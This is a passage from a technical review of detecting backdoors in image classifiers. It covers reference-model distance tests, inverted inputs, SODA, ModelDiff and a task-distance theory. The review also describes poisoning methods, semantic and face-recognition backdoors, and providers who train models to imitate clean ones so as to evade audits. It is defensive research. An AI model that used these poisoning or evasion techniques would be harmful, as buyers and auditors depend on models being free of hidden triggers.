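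The attacker's models also lost accuracy, more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, with patch triggers, accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 60.1%, which a buyer would hardly notice, but on speech commands it fell from 83.3% to 74.8%.

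## Mystery shopping: measuring a suspect model's distance from clean reference models

Berta and colleagues use their 28 reference models to judge how far a suspect model is from clean ones. In their setup, a consumer protection authority orders the suspect model from a provider, a company that trains networks for others. The authority supplies the training data and specifies the architecture and training recipe or finds out what the provider uses. It trains the reference models itself, on hardware it trusts, and checks whether the delivered model behaves like them.

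The authority can look for stickers and other added patterns with existing detectors, so Berta and colleagues focus on semantic backdoors, which those detectors tend to miss.

### Backdoors without an added pattern

A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that occurs naturally in pictures. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (2024), Sun, Sun and colleagues trained one model to label green cars as frogs and another to read the digit 8 on a blue background as a 3. The attacker relabels the training pictures that have the chosen feature and leaves their pixels unchanged. If the feature is rare, accuracy drops little. The digit model was right on 98.2% of clean pictures, and its backdoor worked 98.3% of the time. *Propaganda via AI?* (2025) describes language-model backdoors whose trigger is an idea, such as an ideological position or a reference to a public figure.

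Berta and colleagues study backdoors that respond to things outside the task. The provider trains on D ∪ B, where D is the clean training set and B is a set of extra pictures, all labeled with the target class. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, B contained fruit and vegetables and the target class was "horse".

A backdoor is even harder to find by measuring accuracy when the pictures that trigger it belong to none of the model's classes. A buyer who happened to test green cars would notice the errors, because a green car has a correct label. But a classifier for animals and vehicles has no correct label for an apple, so no labelled test picture can show that its answer is wrong. Such a backdoor could still do harm. For example, if a provider added pictures of a stranger to a face recogniser's training set, the stranger could pass for a particular employee.

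Sun and colleagues built SODA, a detector for semantic backdoors. It artificially raises the activity of each neuron near the output and records how much every class score changes. The pattern of changes for one class usually resembles the average pattern for the others, and SODA flags a class whose pattern is unusually different. In the digit model, the correlation was 0.45 for the target class and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine. In tests by Sun and colleagues, SODA detected all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the 7 clean ones. But like Neural Cleanse, it may fail if every class has a backdoor.

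### How far apart clean models are

Comparing the suspect with clean models avoids that weakness, but it works only if clean models are close to one another on the chosen measure. Weights and the exact positions of decision boundaries are unsuitable measures because they differ too much between clean models.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, measured this while developing a way to recognise stolen models. The owner of a classifier finds 100 inputs that lie just across its decision boundary and records the labels it gives them. She then runs the same inputs through a suspected copy and counts how many labels match. On CIFAR-10, copies that a thief had retrained or compressed matched the original on 71% to 100% of the inputs. Fifty networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, matched it on only 0% to 9%, although all of them had an accuracy of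 91% or 92%.

The same networks can't disagree nearly as often on ordinary pictures. When two networks give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so if each is wrong on 9% of pictures, they disagree on at most 18%.

Agreement of 0% to 9% is below the 10% that random labels would give. In the version of IPGuard that worked best, the program changes a training picture just enough to cross one network's boundary. The other networks probably still recognise the original picture. This result is compatible with the similar maps that Somepalli and colleagues drew for separate runs, because those maps show the general layout of the regions, while IPGuard picks out places where one network's boundary comes unusually close to a picture.

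The authority could reduce some of the variation by choosing a wide network and specifying the starting weights. Somepalli and colleagues also found that very narrow and very wide networks gave highly repeatable boundaries, while networks only just large enough to fit their training data had fragmented regions that changed from run to run. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared the labels from five CIFAR-10 runs and found that using the same starting weights always reduced the disagreement, while showing the pictures in the same order had little effect by itself. These choices would not remove the variation completely. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found that predictions vary between runs even in very simple networks with very simple data.

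*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the variability of a training procedure as the chance that two runs give different labels to a picture drawn from the data. An authority could naturally use this measure, but it ignores everything except the predicted class. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) argues for comparing the gaps between logits instead, since two models can get the same number of pictures right with very different confidence.

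### ModelDiff's decision distance vector

Another approach is to compare how much each model's output changes when the same picture is altered in the same way. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison to find out whether one network was built from another. The two networks may do different jobs, such as recognising flowers and recognising dogs, so their outputs can't be compared directly.

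The program takes a set of normal pictures x<sub>i</sub> and makes an adversarial version x′<sub>i</sub> of each. For a model f, it computes

v<sub>i</sub> = dist(f(x<sub>i</sub>), f(x′<sub>i</sub>)),

where dist is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The list of all the v<sub>i</sub> is the model's decision distance vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

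Suppose there are three pairs of pictures, and a model has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), so the first adversarial change affects it strongly and the second hardly at all. Its similarity to a model with the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) is 0.99. Its similarity to a model with the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) is only 0.40, because that model reacts strongly to the second change instead of the first.

Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of related models. They counted a result as correct only if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs. ModelDiff was correct for 132 pairs (91.7%). It failed on all 12 models that a simulated thief had built by training a different architecture on another model's answers.

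They add adversarial pictures because unrelated models respond similarly to ordinary pictures. Almost any animal classifier gives similar outputs for two cats and a different output for a dog. This similarity makes copies harder to identify, but the authority wants honest models to look alike, so ordinary pictures might suit it better.

Li and colleagues also found no single similarity threshold that suits all types of model. They propose collecting reference models that do a similar job but are unrelated to the original, and setting the threshold at the highest similarity among them. The authority needs reference models for much the same reason, but it treats low similarity as suspicious.

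### From reference models to a verdict

The authority trains 14 clean models, which differ only in random starting weights and the order of training pictures. It also trains 14 backdoored models, each with a randomly chosen target class. Berta and colleagues took the extra pictures for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which has other kinds of object, and those for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, from the rest of ImageNet. For both datasets, they excluded the kind of picture that a clean model most often placed in the target class, since it would be close to a natural backdoor.

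The backdoors worked well. For CIFAR-10 with standard training, the models' average accuracy was 94%, and the backdoored ones assigned 90% of the backdoor pictures to the target class. Many of the backdoored models also tended to assign other kinds of unfamiliar pictures to that class, so an authority that can't guess which pictures the provider chose might still notice the backdoor's effects.

To compare two models, the authority gives both the same set of inputs. For each input, it calculates the cosine distance between their logits:

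d = 1 − (z<sub>1</sub> · z<sub>2</sub>) / (|z<sub>1</sub>| |z<sub>2</sub>|).

Here z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the two lists of logits, the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, and |z| is the length of z as a vector. If one model returns the logits (5, 1, 0) and another returns (10, 2, 0), the distance is 0, because the second model is more confident but its logits are in the same proportions. The distance from the first model is 0.04 for a model that returns (4, 2, 0) and 0.62 for one that returns (1, 5, 0).

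The authority then has to combine the distances into a single number. The standard deviation proved more reliable for this than the average. Suppose two suspects are each compared with a clean model on ten inputs. One has a distance of 0.05 on every input. The other has a distance of 0.01 on nine inputs and 0.41 on the tenth. The average is 0.05 for both, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.12 for the second. Normal variation between runs might produce a small difference across all inputs, while a large difference on a few inputs suggests that the suspect has learned something the clean model has not.

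The suspect's final score is the median of its distances to the clean models, so one unusual clean model in the pool makes little difference. The authority calculates the same score for the models it trained itself and chooses the threshold with the highest Youden's J, as described earlier. Any suspect that scores above the threshold counts as backdoored.

Berta and colleagues tested the procedure by treating each of the 28 models as the suspect in turn and setting the threshold with the other 27. If 26 of the 28 verdicts are correct, the accuracy is 26/28, or 0.929, and

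J = 2 × 0.929 − 1 = 0.86.

The result is the same whether the authority misses two backdoored models, wrongly flags two clean ones, or makes one error of each kind.

### Inverted inputs

The choice of inputs matters most in the calculation. The simplest inputs are the training pictures, or test pictures left out of training. Berta and colleagues also tried adversarial versions of the test pictures, random noise and what they call inverted inputs.

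None of the ordinary pictures shows fruit, so they can reveal a fruit backdoor only through its side effects. The inverted inputs are meant to resemble the pictures the provider added. For each class, the program looks for an input that the suspect model confidently assigns to that class but that doesn't resemble the class's normal pictures.

It starts in the layer just before the logits, where the network represents a picture as a list of features. Let h be the features of a training picture of class y. For any other list of features ĥ, let p<sub>y</sub>(ĥ) be the probability of class y that the model would calculate from it. The program searches for the ĥ that minimises

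0.1 · cos(h, ĥ) − p<sub>y</sub>(ĥ),

where cos is the cosine similarity. For example, features with a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 to the real picture score 0.09 − 0.95 = −0.86. Features with the same probability and a similarity of only 0.1 score −0.94, so the program prefers them. The small factor of 0.1 keeps the program from giving up the class for the sake of being different. Features with a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of −0.5 would score only −0.55.

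The program then trains a small image-generating network until the suspect model computes features close to ĥ for the generated picture and assigns a high probability to class y. Using a generator favours realistic pictures over arbitrary pixel patterns. The authority collects ten pictures per class and replaces any that the suspect assigns to the class with a probability below 0.5.

In the model with the fruit and vegetable backdoor, the inverted pictures for "horse" looked like fruit. These pictures would give an investigator a fair idea of what the provider had done, which she could not learn from the distance alone.

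The corner-pixel example shows why such inputs could reveal a backdoor that test pictures miss. On pictures with a dark corner, the distance between the two classifiers is exactly 0. A search for inputs that strongly activate the target class would light up the corner pixel, and on those inputs the two margins differ by 6. But the search requires access to the suspect's weights, while a comparison on test pictures requires only its logits.

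### Results when the provider does not adapt

The authority can also choose how the provider trains the model. Berta and colleagues compared standard training with two strengths of adversarial training, in which each colour value could change by up to 4/255 or 8/255 of its full range. The table gives J for each set of inputs and for four other methods. Each column covers 14 clean and 14 backdoored models.

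| Inputs or method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted inputs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training pictures | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
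| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP (best of three input sets) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

Test pictures gave the best or tied-best result in every column. With moderate adversarial training, they separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly on both datasets. Adversarial training probably helps because it makes clean models respond more alike, although Berta and colleagues don't test this explanation. Training pictures did worse than test pictures, perhaps because every model has fitted them so closely that the models' responses differ little.

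These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the cosine distance and the standard deviation were chosen as the best of 100 combinations of inputs, distances and ways of combining them, and four of the six columns come from the models used to make that choice. In the other two columns, CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and Imagenette at 8/255, test pictures still reached 1.00 and 0.86, so the choice seems to work on other models too.

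ModelDiff was the strongest rival, presumably because Berta and colleagues used it inside their own procedure, with the same reference models and threshold-setting method. The other three methods worked under less favourable conditions. K-Arm looks for a small trigger, which a semantic backdoor need not have. *SCALE-UP* (2023) tests single inputs using only predicted labels. It multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, because labels tend to be steadier on pictures that activate a backdoor. The authority had no such pictures, so Berta and colleagues combined the scores from other inputs to assess the whole model.

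SODA's low scores are more surprising, since it had made no errors on Sun and colleagues' own models. The backdoors in those models changed the label of a rare variety of a known class, such as green cars, and SODA uses ordinary pictures of that class to help identify the backdoor. A fruit backdoor in a classifier of animals and vehicles has no such source class. A detector's results can therefore depend heavily on what a researcher means by "semantic backdoor".

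When the provider put a different backdoor in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the distance test became easier. With every set of inputs except noise, J was 1.00 for both standard and adversarial training, while SODA scored 0.14 and 0.21. Poisoning every class may defeat SODA, but it also moves the model further from the clean ones.

### Other architectures and tasks

Berta and colleagues repeated the test with three other architectures on CIFAR-10, and with the original architecture on two other datasets, Imagewoof (dog breeds from ImageNet) and VGGFace2 (faces). They trained the VGGFace2 models to recognise 100 people, and the backdoor made the model accept one further person as one of the hundred. All these models had standard training.

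| Inputs | WideResNet | ConvNeXt V2 | Vision transformer | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial pictures | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted inputs | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Training pictures | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

Changing the task harmed the comparison on test pictures much more than changing the architecture, which had little effect. On faces, test pictures gave 21 correct verdicts out of 28, and inverted inputs gave 15, about the same as guessing. Training pictures, which were among the weaker choices elsewhere, did best with 24.

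The lack of adversarial training may be part of the reason, as Berta and colleagues suggest. This backdoor may also disturb the rest of the model less, because an extra face resembles the faces the model already recognizes much more than a pineapple resembles a horse. This weakness is worrying because letting a stranger pass as a known person is one of the most obvious uses for such a backdoor. The backdoor also worked on 96% of the stranger's pictures.

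The authority can choose a task on which its test works. Before ordering any models, it can try all five sets of inputs on its own models and pick the best set. But a provider could backdoor only its face models and supply clean ones for animals and vehicles, so a clean result on an easy task gives only limited reassurance about other tasks.

### A provider who knows the test

The provider described so far does not try to pass the test. Berta and colleagues also consider a provider who knows how the authority measures distance, and who trains a model both to learn the backdoor and to keep its answers on clean pictures close to those of a clean model. They trained groups of models with five different balances between these two aims, all with adversarial training.

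The more closely the provider's models imitated a clean model, the harder their backdoors were to activate, and some backdoors almost stopped working. For much of the analysis, Berta and colleagues left out models with an attack success rate below 25%, since a provider gains little from a backdoor that fails so often.

Test pictures were much less useful on the remaining models, because the provider had trained its model to look clean on that kind of input. Inverted inputs worked best, and their advantage was clearest when the imitation was closest. This makes sense because the provider can suppress the backdoor's side effects on ordinary pictures, but the model must still respond to the backdoor pictures for the backdoor to work. The inverted inputs are derived from the suspect's own weights and can move towards those pictures, although they looked less like fruit when the imitation was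 very close.

The most realistic experiment mixed both kinds of provider. The suspects were 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models, and 15 of the backdoored ones came from a provider who imitated a clean model. The authority's collection of 180 reference models also included both kinds. Berta and colleagues tested random samples of 28 from this collection as well.

| Inputs or method | J with 28 reference models | J with 180 reference models |
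|---|---|---|
| Inverted inputs | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Test pictures | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | – | 0.28 |
| K-Arm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 180 reference models, the inverted inputs gave 43 correct verdicts out of 50 (J = 0.72), compared with 37 for the test pictures. Universal Litmus Patterns, the detector by Kolouri and colleagues that learns from a pool of models, needs more than 28 of them. It also relies on the backdoors in the pool resembling those in the suspects, which they didn't here.

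Using more than six times as many reference models improved the result only slightly. In a separate experiment without adaptive models, Berta and colleagues also found that enlarging the pool made little difference unless it was very small to begin with. The authority doesn't have to foresee the imitation either, since with inverted inputs, a threshold set on ordinary backdoored models also worked well against most of the adaptive ones.

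However, the 15 adaptive suspects came from the three groups with the weakest imitation, so the figures of 0.68 and 0.72 don't show how well the authority would detect the closest imitators, which are the hardest to catch but also have the weakest backdoors.

Berta and colleagues conclude that inverted inputs are the best choice overall, but this is true only if the authority expects providers to adapt. When providers didn't adapt, test pictures did at least as well as inverted inputs on every dataset and architecture except Imagewoof, and on ConvNeXt V2 test pictures scored 0.86 and inverted inputs 0.21. An authority could use both and investigate any model that either one flags, but this would cause more false alarms, and the experiments don't measure how many more.

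The authority could reduce false alarms by ordering a second model from every provider it flags. Suppose it wrongly flags 14% of clean models and misses 14% of backdoored ones, which gives a J of 0.72, and 5 of every 100 providers add a backdoor. After the first order, it would catch about 4 of the 5 dishonest providers and wrongly flag about 13 of the 95 honest ones. If errors on the two orders were independent, about 4 dishonest providers and 2 honest ones would fail both times. Two failures would be a much better basis for an investigation than one, but errors on the same task may not be independent, and a dishonest provider might not add a backdoor to every order.

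### Cost, secrecy and small samples

Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. A rough calculation agrees. The milder adversarial training takes three steps to find an adversarial version of each picture before learning from it, which is about four times the work of standard training. Training 28 such models therefore takes about as much computation as training 112 ordinary ones. This is feasible for a small image classifier, and the authority can use the same reference models for every provider it tests. It would be infeasible for a large model.

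Reusing the models works only while the task stays secret, because a provider who recognises the order can deliver a clean model and continue to cheat its other customers. Berta and colleagues expect the authority to buy through subcontractors, and recommend that it publicly announce that such tests take place, which might deter some providers. The best results came from an order that supplied a well-known academic dataset and asked for adversarial training, a combination that providers would easily notice. The authority would do better to collect its own dataset, but then it can't be sure the published results apply. The method also can't test services that train on the provider's private data, because the authority couldn't make reference models.

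A large distance doesn't prove a backdoor. A provider who stops training early to save money or ignores part of the instructions may also deliver a model far from the clean ones. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about this too. But accusing a provider of planting a backdoor is much more serious than accusing one of inadequate training, so the authority would need further evidence, such as inverted pictures of fruit in the "horse" class.

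Most of the J values are based on only 28 models. Guessing would produce a J of at least 0.36 less than 5% of the time, so the good results are very unlikely to be luck, but their exact size is much less certain. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.58 for a measured J of 0.86, and 0.80 for a perfect 1.00. In the CIFAR-10 columns with adversarial training, just two models account for the difference between test pictures and inverted inputs.

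The range of possible attacks is a harder problem than sample size, because training more models doesn't reduce it. Berta and colleagues call their imitation attack a best effort and accept that someone may find a better one. They say their provider knows the whole method, but it controlled the model's answers only on clean training pictures and did nothing specifically to disrupt the search for inverted inputs. A provider who tried to disrupt that search might lose more of the backdoor, as the closer imitators did, or might find a way to keep it. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

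## Backdoor distance: how similar a poisoned model's task can be to the clean one

Berta and colleagues found that the more closely a provider's models imitated a clean one, the harder their backdoors were to activate. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a general way to think about this trade-off. They measure the distance between the attacker's task and the clean task, and argue that a backdoor becomes harder to detect as this distance shrinks.

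### Comparing tasks instead of models

Tang and colleagues describe a task as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, which gives how often each combination of picture and label occurs. The clean task of a road-sign classifier consists of ordinary signs with their correct labels. The poisoned task adds signs that carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". A well-trained model's class probabilities approximate how often each label goes with a given picture.

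The backdoor distance between the two tasks is

d = max<sub>h</sub> [ E<sub>poisoned</sub> h(x, y) − E<sub>clean</sub> h(x, y) ],

where E is an average over one of the tasks, and h can be any function that gives each pair of picture x and label y a value from 0 to 1. Suppose someone draws one pair from one of the two tasks, and an inspector has to say which task it came from. If h is her probability of raising the alarm, the first average is her true positive rate and the second is her false positive rate. The distance is therefore the best Youden's J that anyone could achieve from a single pair. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have no pairs in common. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, and some of the same researchers restate the theory under that name in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

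For example, a semantic backdoor might make a model label green cars as frogs. If green cars are 1% of all pictures and the attacker relabels all of them, the best h is 1 for a green car labeled "frog" and 0 for everything else, so the distance is 0.01.

### The extra probability on triggered inputs

For backdoors with an added trigger, let P(B) be the share of natural pictures to which the backdoor applies. Let P(A(B)) be the share of natural pictures that already look as if they had the trigger. The attacker includes the triggered pictures with a weight β, so if β is 0.1, they are a tenth as common as the ordinary pictures they come from. The weights in the poisoned task then add up to

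Z = 1 − P(A(B)) + β · P(B),

and dividing each of them by Z turns them into probabilities.

Tang and colleagues also require that a clean model not assign the triggered picture to the target class. Otherwise, replacing a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign would count as adding a trigger, and every clean model would count as backdoored.

Their theorem says that if Z is at least 1, the distance is the extra probability that the poisoned task gives to triggered pictures with their new labels:

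d = Σ max(P<sub>poisoned</sub>(x, y) − P<sub>clean</sub>(x, y), 0),

where the sum covers all triggered pictures x and all labels y. The reason is that every other pair has its clean probability divided by Z, and this can't increase it. All the gains are therefore on triggered pictures, and the best h is 1 where there is a gain and 0 elsewhere.

The condition on Z holds whenever triggered pictures have at least as much weight in the poisoned task as in natural data. It always holds for a sticker that never appears on real signs. It might not hold for sunglasses if many people in the clean data wear them and the attacker adds only a few more.

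Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and the backdoor applies to the nine that are not the target, so P(B) is 0.9. The trigger never occurs naturally, and its weight is 0.1. Then Z = 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09, and triggered pictures with the target label have a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083, in the poisoned task. Their probability in the clean task is 0, so the distance is about 0.083. With a weight of 0.01, the distance is 0.009/1.009, or about 0.009.

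### What a smaller distance costs the attacker

Lowering the weight is the most direct way to reduce the distance, but it gives the network fewer examples to learn the backdoor from. Tang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using backdoors that turn one source class into one target class. A weight of 0.1 meant 500 triggered pictures for a source class of 5,000, and a weight of 0.005 meant 25. Five earlier attacks had an ASR between 83% and almost 100% at the higher weight, but between 8% and 46% at the lower one.

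The attacker can also choose triggered pictures that resemble natural ones, or train the model to keep its outputs on triggered pictures closer to a clean model's. Neither change helps much by itself. The table shows the distance for two kinds of trigger and two sets of outputs, with the weight still at 0.1 and the backdoor still applying to 90% of pictures. In each set of outputs, the rest of the probability goes to the true class.

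| Natural pictures that look triggered | Target class probability: 0% clean, 100% backdoored | Target class probability: 40% clean, 60% backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 9% | 0.090 | 0.018 |

If triggered pictures never occur naturally, the outputs don't affect the distance, because every triggered picture is new whatever its label. If such pictures do occur but the two models label them completely differently, every pairing of a triggered picture with the target label is still new. The distance drops sharply only when both the inputs and the outputs move closer to the clean task.

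An attacker who makes triggered pictures resemble natural ones can't use a bright sticker or any other mark that real pictures lack. But if the trigger is too natural, ordinary pictures will also set it off. In the second row of the table, the backdoored model would get up to 9% of natural pictures wrong, and a buyer who checks accuracy would notice.

Keeping the outputs close makes the backdoor fragile. A model that gives the target class 60% and the true class 40% is near its decision boundary, so a little camera noise or a change in lighting might restore the right label. The buyer could also refuse to act on uncertain predictions. Tang and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rejecting every prediction with a confidence below 0.8, which reduced a clean model's accuracy from 99.35% to 98.61%. They consider this loss too large because it leaves the accuracy 11 standard deviations below the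 average for clean models, and they expect a greater loss on harder tasks such as ImageNet. But the spread among clean models is a poor guide to how much accuracy a buyer needs, and many buyers would give up less than one correct answer in a hundred for some protection.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out that tolerating small changes to the trigger also raises the distance, because more inputs then activate the backdoor. An attacker needs this tolerance for a sticker to work in the rain and from an angle. The report also counts side effects, which are pictures without the trigger for which the backdoored model gives a different output from clean models.

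The programme's tests suggest that an attacker can't always make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable. The testers ran existing detectors on question-answering models whose backdoors were too weak for the official test, and the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. They also tried the four best detectors from a later round on 12 larger language models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%. All four had scored 1.0 on the official models, but their results on these 12 varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The size of that drop is very uncertain because there were only 12 models.

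### Why earlier stealthy attacks stayed far from the clean task

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by β · P(B). This normalised distance is close to 1 if the attacker has gained almost nothing by the choice of trigger or outputs. They also estimate κ, which is P(B) divided by P(A(B)), or how many times rarer the triggered pictures are in nature than the ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 results at a weight of 0.1 were:

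| Attack | κ (approximate) | Normalised distance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 400 | 0.98 | 99.97% |
| SIG | 420 | 0.99 | 98.10% |
| Wasserstein Backdoor | 55 | 0.67 | 83.38% |
| Composite Backdoor | 61 million | 1.00 | 86.69% |
| Input-Aware Backdoor | 45,000 | 1.00 | 98.09% |
| Tang and colleagues' attack | 22 | 0.37 | 99.85% |

Four of the five earlier attacks hardly reduced the distance. BadNets uses a small patch, which keeps the altered picture fairly close to the original, but the backdoored model's output on that picture is completely different from a clean model's. SIG is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern. It disguises the poisoned training data, but the model still performs much the same task as one with a BadNets backdoor.

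Composite Backdoor blends two ordinary pictures of particular classes. Its κ is so high because such blends almost never occur in real data, even though their features are all natural. Input-Aware Backdoor makes a different trigger for each picture to make trigger inversion harder. Its triggers must carry more information, and they alter the picture more than twice as much as the BadNets patch does.

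Wasserstein Backdoor is the exception. It trains the network to represent triggered pictures internally much like ordinary ones, which also brings the outputs closer. But it had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the six attacks, and at a weight of 0.005 it worked on only 7.7% of triggered pictures.

Tang and colleagues' attack brings both inputs and outputs closer together, and it still worked on 79% of triggered pictures at the lowest weight. The loss of reliability therefore comes from particular triggers and training methods, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. The theorem doesn't cover the 79% result, because at such a low weight triggered pictures are rarer in the poisoned task than in nature.

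### Does a smaller distance make detection harder?

Tang and colleagues tested the link on CIFAR-10, German road signs, ImageNet and VGGFace2 faces. For each dataset, they trained 200 clean models and 200 backdoored ones for each of the six attacks, 5,600 models in all. The weight was always 0.1. They ran six detectors, including K-Arm and MNTD, and took the highest accuracy any of them reached against each attack. They define detectability as twice the difference between that accuracy and 50%, so an accuracy of 86% gives 0.72. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, this is the best detector's J.

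| Attacks | Normalised distance on the four datasets | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, SIG, Composite, Input-Aware | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Wasserstein | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Tang and colleagues' attack | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

The correlation between the two measures was 0.978, and they differed by 0.045 on average. However, the 24 results form only three clusters, so any measure that gave four attacks high values, one a middle value and one a low value would have correlated strongly with detectability.

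The correlation also depends heavily on MNTD, which was the best detector against the Wasserstein, Composite and Input-Aware attacks on every dataset. Without it, the highest detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 80% against both the Wasserstein attack (distance 0.67) and the Input-Aware attack (distance 1.00), although their distances differ. On the road signs, the Input-Aware attack would be slightly harder to detect than the Wasserstein attack. Su and colleagues had found MNTD little better than guessing, so a buyer can't count on it.

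In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues varied the distance within a single type of attack. They used their own backdoor attack to train 200 CIFAR-10 models at each of nine target distances, then tested the models with the detectors K-Arm and SCAn. Detectability rose with distance (correlation 0.98). This is better evidence because the type of attack stayed the same, but it covers only one dataset and two detectors.

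The exact distances are doubtful, because the two lowest CIFAR-10 figures are below the theoretical minimum. Natural images can offset at most P(B)/κ of the probability on triggered inputs, so for a backdoor with one source class out of ten, the normalised distance must be at least about 0.99 − 1/(βκ). With the reported κ, this minimum is 0.81 for the Wasserstein attack and 0.53 for Tang and colleagues' own attack, but the reported distances are 0.67 and 0.37.

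The problem may be the estimate of κ. Tang and colleagues use an image-generating network to judge how probable a picture is, and they compare the sizes of two regions of image space by average width. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 19 trillion times the volume, so width is a very poor measure of size.

None of these experiments tests how the weight affects detection, because the weight was fixed and the normalisation divides it out. Other experiments by Su and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues support the expected direction, since detection improved when the attacker poisoned more pictures.

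### When the inspector chooses the inputs

Before normalisation, the distance for the BadNets models on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.01, yet several detectors found all or nearly all of them. At a distance of 0.01, a single random pair from the poisoned task provides almost no evidence of the backdoor. With 30 random pairs, the best J in the worked example would be 0.92 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.24 at a weight of 0.01. But an inspector can choose her own inputs, including ones that hardly ever occur in either task, so she doesn't have to wait for a triggered picture to appear.

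In the corner-pixel example, she needs at most 784 queries to find the trigger. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the distance about nine times smaller, but she needs no more queries than before as long as training still gives the pixel enough influence to flip labels. The inverted inputs of Berta and colleagues have the same advantage, because the program uses the suspect's weights to find them instead of drawing them from natural pictures.

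Keeping the outputs close protects the attacker better against such an inspector. Tang and colleagues prove that when triggered pictures are exactly as common in the poisoned task as in nature, the backdoored model's probability for the target class exceeds the clean model's, on average, by no more than the normalised distance. In the earlier table, the normalised distance for the 40% and 60% outputs is 0.018/0.09, or 0.2, which equals the difference between them. An inspector who found the right inputs would see a gap of 20 percentage points and might mistake it for normal variation between clean models. This limit is not useful for a trigger that never occurs naturally, because the two models can disagree completely on it however small the attacker makes the weight.

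Tang and colleagues suggest that detectors should look for differences in inputs and outputs together. This would require estimating which inputs are natural, which is hard, as their own difficulties with κ show. A buyer also can't calculate a suspect model's backdoor distance without the trigger.

### Similar tasks, different weights

A small backdoor distance allows two models to have similar weights but doesn't guarantee it. Two honest training runs on the same data have a backdoor distance of 0, but their weights can be very different. Tang and colleagues give only a lower limit on the difference in weights. Using an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, they show that a backdoored model's weights must be far from a clean model's if the backdoor distance is large.

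An inspector with access to the weights may therefore find a backdoor that hardly changes the task. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a network's internal features, which can be similar for triggered and ordinary pictures even when different internal mechanisms produce them. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), defences that work on the weights easily countered attacks designed to hide in the inputs and features.

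*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses total variation distance, but applies it to the complete descriptions of clean and backdoored models, including their weights. Comparing the models themselves is necessary to guarantee that someone who reads the weights can't detect the backdoor.

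## Traces in weights and internal activations

The final layer is a natural place to start when inspecting a suspect classifier's millions of weights, because every backdoor has to give the target class the highest score there.

### The target class's weights

The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features it receives from the rest of the network, usually plus a constant bias. Each class has its own weights, one per feature. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found that the weights of the backdoor's target class tend to be higher on average than those of the other classes.

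They attribute this to how training changes the weights. Suppose the network sees a bird and gives "bird" a probability of 70%. Training then adds 0.3 · η · z to the bird weights, where z is the list of features and η is a small step size, and subtracts the same total from the weights of the other classes. A clean class gains features only from its own pictures, while the target class also gains them from the poisoned pictures of every other class, because a bird with a sticker still has most of a bird's features. In most networks these features come from ReLU units and can't be negative, so the extra gains raise the target's average weight.

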